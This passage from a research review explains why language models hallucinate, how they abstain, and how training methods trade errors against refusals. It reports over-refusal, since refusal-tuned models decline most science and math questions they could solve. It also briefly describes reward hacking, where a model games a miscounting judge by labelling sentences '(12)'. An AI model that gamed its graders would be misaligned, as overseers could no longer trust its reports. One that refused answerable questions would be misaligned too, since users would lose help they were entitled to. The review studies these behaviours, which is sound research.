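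The argument also assumes that facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing in the question suggests the answer. For many facts the question does offer a hint, as the guesses from names show. Models can also get facts wrong even when those facts are often repeated. Web pages and CVs often repeat publication titles, yet language models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this can happen when a model is poorly suited to a task, such as counting letters when its input consists of tokens.

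The theorem also does not make false statements inevitable in a finished chatbot. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, so $\delta$ would be large. Post-training can make a model say "I don't know" more often if its developers reward that answer.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Scoring by accuracy alone is the same as setting $t$ to 0, so guessing always scores better on average than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular evaluations and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench's grading instructions could rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

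This can mislead, as a test of two OpenAI models shows. Kalai and colleagues gave both models the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, first without a scoring rule and then with an instruction never to abstain.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to answer | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
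| o4-mini, told to answer | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini has higher accuracy but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini has slightly higher accuracy. The original gap therefore came from GPT-5-mini declining to answer, not from a lack of knowledge.

The same figures show that GPT-5-mini had a usable signal of which answers to withhold. Of the answers it gave without being told to guess, 43% were right. Telling it to guess added answers to about 62% of the questions but raised the share of questions it answered correctly by only 5.8 points. Assuming its other answers stayed much the same, about 9% of the extra answers were right. The experiment doesn't show whether o4-mini had such a signal too, because none of the prompts gave that model a reason to abstain.

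### Four frontier models

In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce errors in four leading models of the time. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the user gets the first one, and otherwise the model abstains. The results below are for SimpleQA, without any scoring rule in the prompt. Each error rate is the accuracy minus the published score with a 1-point penalty.

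| Model | Right, normally | Right, with the check | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

In every model, the check removed more wrong answers than right ones. For GPT-5, it removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. Disagreement between two attempts was therefore a usable signal of error, but the models' ordinary replies didn't reflect it. The remaining errors are those where the two attempts agreed, which repeated sampling can't catch, and those where the model wrongly classified the attempts as agreeing.

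The check also lowered all four models' accuracy, which gives developers who compete on accuracy a reason to leave it out. Open rubrics removed that conflict. At $t = 0$, where abstaining makes no sense, the researchers had each model choose the better of its two answers, and every model's accuracy rose by 1 or 2 points. At higher thresholds, the check raised every model's score.

Stating the rule in the prompt also raised the models' scores without the check. With a penalty of 1 point per error, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose by only 0.03. Some of the models' errors were therefore guesses that they could withhold when asked.

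All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question. A negative score at $t = 0.75$ means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right. We can't tell from the published scores whether the remaining errors were low-confidence guesses that broke the rule or confident mistakes that followed it. We would need to know the model's confidence in each answer.

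Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes declined SimpleQA questions that it could answer. It normally gave no answer to about a third of the questions. When it was told to always answer, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so it could answer roughly a quarter of the questions it had been declining. Some of those extra correct answers will be lucky guesses, but few SimpleQA questions are easy enough for a model to guess right that often.

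### Responding to the wording, not the penalty

Models may abstain more after a warning simply because the prompt mentioned abstaining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of post-training. With Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule at $t = 0.75$, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Without the scoring rule, the same line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

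Raising the threshold $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect on abstention with the extra line (−0.8 points) and lowered it by 5.5 points without the line. On average, a model declined at one threshold but answered at a stricter one on 13.5% of the questions. No policy could justify this if the model's confidence in the answer stayed the same.

To test whether these models lacked a signal or failed to use it, Moon showed them their own answer and the probability that it was correct, say 70%, and asked whether to give it. A model that follows the rule gives this answer at $t = 0.5$ and withholds it at $t = 0.9$. On a scale where following the rule scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the average was 0.037. Even with the probability in the prompt, the models hardly applied the threshold. The test is less clear for two of the four model families, which gave their own estimate about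 as much weight as the stated one.

Moon also applied the threshold outside the model. Each model judged in a separate chat whether its answer was correct, and a program converted this judgement into a calibrated probability and compared it with $t$. At thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the program let through 46%, 17% and 4% of the answers, of which 71%, 82% and 89% were right. The models' judgements therefore contained a usable signal, but Moon had fitted the conversion to marked answers to the same set of questions. When Moon calibrated it on one trivia set and applied it to another with more obscure subjects, the result at $t = 0.75$ was worse than declining everything.

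Larger models can be just as unresponsive to penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 99%, yet the models still answered almost everything. The researchers then used each model's confidence rating to decide which answers to keep. On a very hard set of expert questions, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score under high penalties from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

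Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had useful confidence estimates but did not use them. The improvement from applying the ratings is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Declining every question scores 0, and all ten models scored below 0 even with the ratings applied. Almost any rule that withheld most answers would therefore have raised scores on these questions, whether or not the ratings identified the right answers to keep.

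Some models act on their confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes a test of GPT-4o on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. Without the option to abstain, it was right 63.7% of the time. With abstaining as a fifth option, it answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and declined the rest. Its confidence when it had to answer predicted which questions it would later decline far better than the questions' difficulty did.

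Yet the answers GPT-4o withdrew were not much less accurate than those it kept. The share of questions it answered correctly fell by 33.7 points, so about 60% of the withdrawn answers had been right, compared with 69% of the ones it still gave. Its confidence in the first round had strongly predicted which answers were right, but it shifted only gradually from declining to answering as that confidence rose, and so withdrew right answers that a strict cut-off would have kept. The prompt probably added to the loss, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

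The same researchers changed Gemma 3 27B's confidence by steering its activations. Between the strongest push towards low confidence and the strongest push towards high confidence, abstention fell from 66.5% to 7.0%, while accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. A model's abstention rate can therefore change much more than the accuracy of its answers.

Prompt wording also affected how often models abstained. When told to abstain below a given confidence threshold, GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose. The same instruction had little effect on Gemma until the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and picked the one that worked best. A model that keeps answering under one prompt may therefore abstain under another, so a careful test would use several wordings and change only the threshold within each.

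### What abstention costs

Even a model that follows the rule perfectly will withhold right answers if its confidence doesn't separate them well from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and calculated how many right answers it would have to withhold to cut its error rate to 5%.

| AUROC of the confidence score | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
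| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | About 28% |
| 0.95 or higher | Less than 5% |

If a model would get 75 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and the 5% means five errors per 100 questions asked, it has to withhold 20 wrong answers. At an AUROC of 0.71, it also withholds 39 right answers, so users get 41 answers, 5 of them wrong. At an AUROC of 0.85, it withholds about 21 right answers.

Good calibration doesn't prevent this loss. Published AUROC values mostly fall between the first two rows, so strict abstention causes a large loss with current methods. The figures come from one simulated distribution of confidence, and other distributions with the same AUROC would give somewhat different losses.

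GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA can be compared with the simulation. Under its default policy, the model gave about 27% fewer right answers and about 73% fewer wrong ones than it would have by always guessing. This raises the score from −55 to −5 per 100 questions if each wrong answer loses 1 point, but lowers the score if wrong answers carry no penalty.

Developers may reasonably disagree about how confident a model should be before it answers, so its refusal rate partly reflects how they intend it to be used. A cautious medical assistant and a quiz program could have the same knowledge and the same confidence in every answer, yet decline very different numbers of questions.

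### Questions that nobody could answer

Many studies of abstention use questions that have no definite answer, which is a different problem from a closed-book question whose answer the model lacks.

| Question | What is missing | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Brenda Johnston born? | The fact, in this model's parameters | "I don't know" |
| When did Obama win his third presidential election? | A true premise | He won only two |
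| The vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. How much does my dog need? | The dog's weight | Ask for the weight |
| Will it rain in Honolulu on 1 May 2060? | An answer that anyone has | Nobody can know yet |

Only the first question tests whether the model can recognise a gap in its own knowledge. The second may require knowledge, since a model has to know how many elections Obama won before it can reject the premise. The third would be unanswerable even for a model that knew every fact. A model can do well on one kind of question and badly on another.

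*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. The questions fall into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, events after the model's training, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. Questions about later events come closest to missing knowledge, because an answer exists but the model could not have learned it. Any reply that avoids a definite answer, including a request for details, counts as abstention.

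Abstention hardly improved with model size across Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Training models to reason made it worse, and two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary chat models they came from. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions, the main focus of such training. Letting one of the reasoning models reason at greater length raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

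The models' written reasoning often expressed doubt, but the final answer left it out. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the rewards used in training favour definite answers. Results from the Tülu 3 models, whose developers published a copy after each stage of post-training, are consistent with this. Abstention generally improved through the first two stages and worsened in the last, which rewards answers that a program can verify. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved results for both ordinary and reasoning models.

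*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in seven reasoning models from six families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. All seven were better at answering answerable questions than at declining unanswerable ones, and this gap was larger than in the ordinary chat versions. The models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning anyway. People did better, but their task was easier because they saw examples first and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". A new training reward improved the models' abstention by 14.7% on average, on test questions from the same benchmarks as the training questions.

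In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models mathematics problems that lacked key information or made no sense, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The models did so for only 17–54% of the problems. But in most cases, probes trained on the models' activations could tell solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning.

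The researchers also interrupted the models' reasoning at many points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the problems where a model had run out of space without answering, it correctly said "I don't know" at some interruption. With so many chances, some of these answers could be accidental, so the researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many explanations were right. But that request reveals that the problem is flawed, so a model could explain the flaw correctly without having noticed it before the hint.

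The gap between what a probe can detect and what the model does is even wider in Llama 3.1 8B. The test used 3,369 questions, about 30% of them unanswerable, for example because they were hypothetical, subjective or contradictory. A linear probe applied at the end of the question, halfway through the model's layers, separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds). The model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

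The answerable questions came from trivia collections and the unanswerable ones did not, so the two kinds probably differ in topic and style, and a probe could score very well just by recognising trivia questions. Its score therefore doesn't establish that the model recognised the unanswerable questions and answered them anyway. On average, the unanswerable questions that the model answered were slightly further towards the "unanswerable" end of the scale than those it declined, which is hard to explain if the model uses that signal to decide whether to answer. Without an intervention on the activations, the probe shows only that the two kinds of question can be distinguished from the activations. A signal that detects one kind of problem may not help with another, just as refusal training worked for unfamiliar people but not for false associations.

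The model also declined 641 of the answerable questions, or 27%, a slightly higher rate than for the unanswerable ones. Some of those refusals may have been sensible because the model lacked the answer, but it may also have declined questions whose answers it had stored. Asking the 641 questions again, with an instruction to guess, would be a first step towards separating the two cases.

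## Which fix works for which kind of error

Missing facts, failed recall and overstated guesses need different fixes. Several fixes for one kind of error make another kind more common.

### Missing knowledge

Retrieval supplies a fact without changing the model. A search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models on four sets of questions, with and without retrieved documents. The table shows the averages before any extra training.

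| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no documents | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |

With retrieval, Qwen gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Llama also gave more right answers, but its wrong answers didn't fall, because it declined less often. Its wrong answers increased most on MuSiQue, where each question requires several facts, rising from 64.7% to 73.0%. Documents that are on topic but lack the answer may encourage a model to guess. Yona and colleagues add that a model must be able to gauge its own uncertainty to decide when to search and how much weight to give what it finds.

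The alternative is to train the fact into the parameters. Fine-tuning on a list of new facts takes much less compute than repeating pretraining, but it has a side effect. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues measured it in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on closed-book questions about 12 kinds of fact. They kept the number of training questions fixed and varied the share labelled unknown on their four-level scale. The test questions concerned other facts, so test accuracy measured how well the model still used what it had learned in pretraining.

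The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned all the examples, and test accuracy had dropped. With equal numbers of known and unknown examples, it fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. With only unknown examples, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8% overall, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on "highly known" facts, the ones the model had been most reliable on.

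A simple regression describes accuracy across all the runs, in percent:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and the other two counts are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. Learning an unknown fact lowers accuracy by about as much as learning a known one raises it. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on seven kinds of fact absent from the training data. For instance, learning where places are can lead to more errors about who founded a company.

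Stopping training early or removing the unknown examples prevents most of the harm. But both work by keeping the model from learning the new facts, so neither helps someone who wants to add them.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* reports a way to add facts with much less damage. The researchers first trained a model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a copy. They then trained it on known and unknown facts together, with an extra term in the training objective:

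$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(P_{\text{saved}} \,\|\, P_{\text{current}}\right)$$

The first term rewards the right answer. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, measures how far the current model's token probabilities have moved from the saved copy's. This approach is called self-distillation. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Training | New facts learned | Old facts still right |
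|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | None in the data | 96% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95% | 78% |
| Self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning | 91% |
| Updating only the attention layers | 1% | 93% |

The last row suits a developer who wants to teach a format or style and would prefer that the model not learn new facts from the examples. Penalties on how far the parameters themselves move did not work and left accuracy on old facts at 78–84%.

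Both methods also helped in a more realistic test, on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions paired with answers. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on a separate set of facts fell 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training. Attention-only training slightly reduced the quality of the model's replies, but self-distillation did not.

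The later study suggests that learning one fact damages another because similar names interfere with each other. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues had suspected that the model learns a habit of answering without a basis. In the later study, the researchers taught the model the countries of invented places, some with plausible names such as "Bergadena" and others with codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after a million plausible names, but by no more than 4 after a million codes. Names that mixed the two led to a drop in between. The researchers think that teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how similar the two names are in its activations.

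The habit explanation could still be true in a narrower form, though. A model could learn to answer without a basis only when a name looks like the ones in training, and that habit would not spread from codes to real cities either. Self-distillation would suppress both processes, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right.

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it less likely to decline questions it can't answer. *SEAT* (2025) reports that before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations distinguished real facts from invented ones, and the model often declined questions about the invented ones. After ordinary fine-tuning on new facts, that distinction disappeared and the model answered assertively. Updating only a small part of the parameters preserved more of the original behaviour. A developer who adds facts therefore has to retest the model's refusals as well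 as its old knowledge.

### Recall failure

Errors about facts the model already knows are easier to fix. Calderon and colleagues found that letting the model think is often enough. Changing the prompt can also work, especially when fine-tuning caused the failure.

*Knowing but Not Saying* (August 2026) tested how medical fine-tuning affected a model's accuracy on the same trivia questions in open and multiple-choice form. Accuracy on the open questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, but multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. The first token of the right answer also stayed near the top of the model's ranking.

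The researchers then read 300 wrong answers that the fine-tuned model gave to questions the original Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly. In 77.3% of them, the problem was format or length. The medical training examples paired each answer with an explanation, and the model had started to explain its trivia answers too. Some replies began with the correct token but continued into an explanation, so they were marked wrong because the grading required an exact match. When the researchers put four sample questions and answers in the prompt, the fine-tuned model answered 90% of the 300 questions correctly.

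Of the 300 answers that seemed forgotten, about 232 had the wrong form, and the new prompt recovered about 270. Even if those included all 232, at least 38 came from the other 68. Some of those were correct answers in words that the grader didn't accept, and others may have been real recall failures. At most 30 answers remained lost, so most of the apparent forgetting was neither ignorance nor false belief. The sample comes from one model and one kind of fine-tuning, and losses after training on conflicting facts could look quite different.

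The study's own training fix worked less well than the prompt. It resembles self-distillation, but keeps the model close to its original probabilities on 10,000 Wikipedia passages instead of on the training questions. On trivia, it recovered about 36% of Llama's lost accuracy, 27% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and only 4% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Ordinary training on the same passages, as text to predict, lowered accuracy further in five of six comparisons, so exposure to general text is evidently a poor substitute for preserving the model's own probabilities.

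Post-training can also improve recall beyond its original level, depending on the examples used. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues compared fine-tuning on "highly known" facts with fine-tuning on "maybe known" ones, which the model gets right only with some prompts. Using maybe-known facts instead raised accuracy on other maybe-known facts from 60.1% to 69.9% and left accuracy on highly known facts at about 98%. Accuracy on unknown facts stayed at or below 1%, so the gain came from facts the model already held in some form.

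Reinforcement learning can achieve more. The model tries each question several times, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, giving it 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Accuracy on new questions from that set rose from 38.7% to 56.3%, compared with 40.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. On biomedical questions it rose from 55.8% to 66.0%. The model had declined to answer only 0.3% of the biomedical questions before training, so attempting more of them can't account for the gain, and the training questions would have taught it few biomedical facts. The most likely explanation is that it got better at recalling facts it already knew.

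As a side effect, the model stopped declining to answer altogether. Wei and colleagues saw the same effect in Llama without retrieval, where their version of this reward raised right answers by 4.6 points and wrong answers by 10.2. A fix for recall can therefore replace honest refusals with overstated guesses.

### Weak inferences stated as fact

The obvious remedy for such guesses is refusal tuning, which trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions it has answered wrongly. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues relabeled the unknown half of one of their training sets this way. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 36 right and 22 wrong, compared with 43 and 57 before. The new labels also prevented the damage from long training, since the model no longer had to learn the unknown facts.

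Such gains don't always carry over to other questions. Gao and colleagues refusal-tuned Llama on Natural Questions, then tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. It declined 87.8% of them, and the share it answered correctly fell from 81.7% to 10.3%. In Wei and colleagues' test on school mathematics, another refusal-tuned Llama declined 91.3% of the problems, though the untuned model had solved 83.0%. Both models had learned to refuse many questions they could have answered. Refusal training can also leave models refusing too little. After such training, Cheang and colleagues' models still gave most of the wrong answers that relied on the person's name.

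In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark where models may use both retrieved documents and their own knowledge, fine-tuned models similarly declined more of the questions they should decline but attempted fewer of the ones they could answer. One method taught the model to decline whenever the documents lacked the answer, even if the model could have answered from its own knowledge. That method cut answer accuracy from 49.1% to 22.7%.

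#### Why fixed labels go stale

Refusal tuning assumes that a model will still be unable to answer the questions it failed before training, but fine-tuning can improve recall. Suppose a model fails every attempt at a question, so a researcher labels the question "I don't know". Training on other questions then improves the model's recall enough that it could answer this one. The label still teaches the model to refuse, and the model also learns to refuse other questions it could have answered.

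*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) calls this dynamic conflict. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the multiple-choice questions it answered best, and correctness improved for 69% of the questions that had started below 0.5. Any rise counted, however small, so fewer than 69% had become answerable, but the shift is still large given that the labels stay fixed.

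Wei and colleagues checked whether such labels help reinforcement learning. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and marked the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was correct. When they rewarded refusals on the marked questions, their best method's average score, right answers minus wrong ones, fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the fixed labels but did not test updated ones.

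#### Rewarding abstention

Their best method, which is simpler, gives a right answer 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. This is the penalty rule with a threshold of 0.5. For each question, training compares every attempt with the average of its group. If two attempts are wrong and two are refusals, the average is −0.5, so refusing becomes more likely. If half the attempts are right and half are refusals, the average is 0.5, so refusing becomes less likely. No one has to label the question in advance, because the model's current attempts determine whether refusing becomes more or less likely.

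Without retrieval, this cut Llama's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, while right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. Qwen's wrong answers fell further, from 61.4% to 12.9%, but it also lost more right answers, which fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

The reward for a refusal sets how cautious the model should be. If that reward is $a$, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the model's confidence exceeds $(1+a)/2$. Wei and colleagues tried three values of $a$ on CRAG, the question set they used for training, using Llama with retrieved documents.

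| Reward for refusing | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Going from the first row to the second removes about seven wrong answers for each right one lost. The next step removes more right answers than wrong ones. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a higher reward for "I don't know" turned more errors into refusals. Teaching refusals through fine-tuning first did not help in the way the researchers had expected.

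Training with a fixed reward gives a model one confidence threshold, but different uses need different thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) therefore trains models to follow a stated confidence target, so the threshold can change without a separate program to apply it.

The reward of 1, 0 and −1 can also fail outright. Early in training, most groups that contain refusals otherwise contain only wrong answers, and every such group makes refusing more likely. In one of Gao and colleagues' runs, the model soon refused every question, so all the attempts in a group had the same reward and learning stopped. They call this the abstention trap.

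KARL changes the reward from question to question. A refusal earns the full reward if none of the attempts in the question's group is right, and otherwise earns the same reward as an error. In the first stage of training, KARL rewards only right answers on half of the questions, which strengthens recall before the model learns caution. The table compares the methods for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Natural Questions (NQ).

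| Training | NQ: right | NQ: wrong | Biomedical: right | Biomedical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 55.8% | 43.9% |
| Refusal tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 27.9% | 6.5% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 66.0% | 34.0% |
| Fixed reward (1, 0, −1) | 34.9% | 11.5% | 39.0% | 4.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 57.7% | 9.5% |

KARL seems to cut the untrained model's errors without lowering accuracy, but its accuracy on Natural Questions is 13.6 points below the 56.3% reached by training for right answers alone. Most of its advantage over the fixed reward seems to come from the recall stage. With the changing reward alone, the model got 36.0% right and 14.0% wrong, close to the fixed reward's results.

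KARL's rule can also encourage overstatement, because one lucky success marks a question as answerable, and a refusal then scores as badly as an error. If a model has a 10% chance of being right and tries eight times, it has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. The reward then favours a guess that will probably be wrong.

#### Making the answer less specific

Refusing to answer withholds partial knowledge. If a model gives a different birth date for Albert Einstein on every attempt, but always in 1879, it can still usefully report the year. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) describes training models to give this kind of partial answer.

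Researchers asked four models for the dates and places of birth and death of 1,640 prominent people, 20 times each. They looked for the most specific value, such as a year or a country, that at least 16 of the 20 answers supported, and fine-tuned the model to state it. If the answers had nothing specific enough in common, the target was "I don't know". For other kinds of fact, such as a book's author, the target was the most specific correct description that the model consistently ranked above 20 wrong alternatives.

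Plain accuracy would favour vague answers, so the researchers also scored how informative a correct answer is. For dates, the score is the share of the uncertainty that the answer removes, on a logarithmic scale that starts from a 1,000-year interval and ends at a single day. A correct year earns

$$\frac{\ln(1000/1)}{\ln(1000 \times 365)} \approx 0.54$$

A correct century scores 0.18, a correct day scores 1, a refusal scores 0, and any error scores −1. The table shows the results for dates, with average scores multiplied by 100.

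| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Score before | Score after | Score with one fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 14% | 56% | −74 | 3 | 3 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% | 70% | −24 | 30 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% | 70% | 20 | 38 | 29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% | 63% | −3 | 16 | 30 |

The last column gives the score from trimming all the untrained model's dates to a single level of precision, such as the year. This is a demanding comparison because the researchers chose the level afterwards to give the best score. Training clearly beat it for Ministral and Qwen, so those models had learned more than to be equally vague about every date. For Gemma, cutting every date to the year would have worked better than training.

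Results on places were mixed. Qwen's accuracy rose by 25 points, but Ministral's fell by 12, although its score improved. On kinds of fact that were absent from the training data, training raised Gemma's share of correct answers from 25% to 36%. Gemma also replaced many refusals with errors, which made up 916 of the 1,103 cases where one of the study's measures scored the original reply higher. Ellinger and Groh suspect the cause is their threshold of 16 in 20, which encourages an answer despite some disagreement.

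On all three sets of new questions, all four models became less specific more often when their original confidence was low, as they were trained to do. But their answers aren't yet dependable. When the researchers ranked right answers above refusals and refusals above errors, a generic reply such as "an author" still beat every model more often than it lost.

### Confident false association

Training a model to give the answer most of its attempts agree on can reinforce errors when the model is confidently wrong. If 18 of 20 attempts say that Obama was born in Chicago, Ellinger and Groh's method would train the model to say "Chicago", a risk they acknowledge in general terms. Rewarding abstention is also of little help here, because the model's confidence doesn't indicate that the answer is wrong.

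A more direct approach is to ask the model to admit its faults. In 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a "confession" after an answer, listing the instructions they should have followed and whether they had done so. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that training rewards the confession only for honesty, and that admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer.

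In one experiment, the model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words for a judge that was bad at counting. It learned to cheat by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting failures in the answers, but the model's confessions, graded by the same judge, became nearly 100% accurate. Admitting the cheat was easier than defending it, and the judge could check a miscounted sentence once the confession pointed to it.

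The ability to confess errors did not carry over to hallucinations, according to Yona and colleagues, who argue that training can't make a model report errors it doesn't represent internally. Consistent with this, Barak and colleagues found that confessions fail more often when the model was confused than when it broke a rule on purpose. A model that strongly links Obama to Chicago has no internal sign of an error to report, unlike one that writes the count "(12)" after a longer sentence, where the mistake is visible in the text.

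That can't be the whole explanation, because many hallucinations are low-confidence guesses, and models do carry signals about those. The grading may also contribute. Barak and colleagues note that their judge doesn't need the correct answers, which lets them train on almost any task. But without those answers, the judge can't detect that a plausible birthplace is false, so it can't reliably reward the model for expressing doubt about it. Confession training with a judge that checks facts would help separate the two explanations.

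An external check doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Retrieval can provide one when the user asks a question, if the system searches even when the model seems sure, or during training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward, based on retrieved documents, that gives full marks for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty and none for an error. A model could earn full marks by declining every question, but Qwen3-8B, trained with this reward, declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set about mostly obscure subjects, and lost less than 15% of its accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the fact that keeping the confident right answers requires the smallest change in behaviour. The results don't show how many of the errors the model stopped making were confident ones.

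*CalibraRL* (2026) targets confident errors by adding a penalty that is larger when the model gave a wrong answer a high probability. Its reward for abstaining depends on how often the model's other attempts at the same question succeed. Such a penalty can weaken false associations in the training questions. For new questions, the model would need a signal that distinguishes false associations from facts, and Cheang and colleagues found only weak ones.

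The remaining option is to train on corrected data, though the case for it rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Examples that pair Obama with Honolulu should strengthen that link until it is stronger than the wrong one to Chicago. The fine-tuning studies suggest two difficulties. Changing one fact may disturb facts about similar names, as happened with Bergadena and Milan. Self-distillation limits this disturbance, but it also keeps the model close to its earlier answers. Those answers are spread over many candidates when the model doesn't know a fact, but here they concentrate on Chicago, so self-distillation would work against the correction. Leaving the corrected questions out of the distillation term might avoid this.

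When an error calls for two fixes, it makes sense to test recall before adding facts, since a better prompt carries none of the risks of fine-tuning. It also makes sense to improve recall before training abstention, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse questions it could have answered.

| Diagnosis | Test that points to it | Suitable fix | Known side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Many samples, source text and thinking all fail to produce the answer | Retrieval, or training on the fact with self-distillation | Retrieval can turn refusals into errors; ordinary fine-tuning damages known facts and weakens abstention |
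| Recall failure | The answer appears with source text, a cue or thinking | Thinking, or post-training on half-known facts | Rewarding only right answers ends abstention |
| Right answer in the wrong form | The full reply contains the answer, or sample answers in the prompt restore it | A few sample answers in the prompt | None reported |
| Overstated weak inference | Repeated answers disagree, but the wording is flat | A reward for abstaining, hedging, or a less specific answer | Some right answers disappear; specificity training can replace refusals with errors |
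| Confident false association | Repeated answers agree on an error that depends on the subject's name | Outside checking; corrected data, with less evidence | Retrieved text may itself be wrong; corrections may disturb facts about similar names |

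## What benchmark scores show about knowledge

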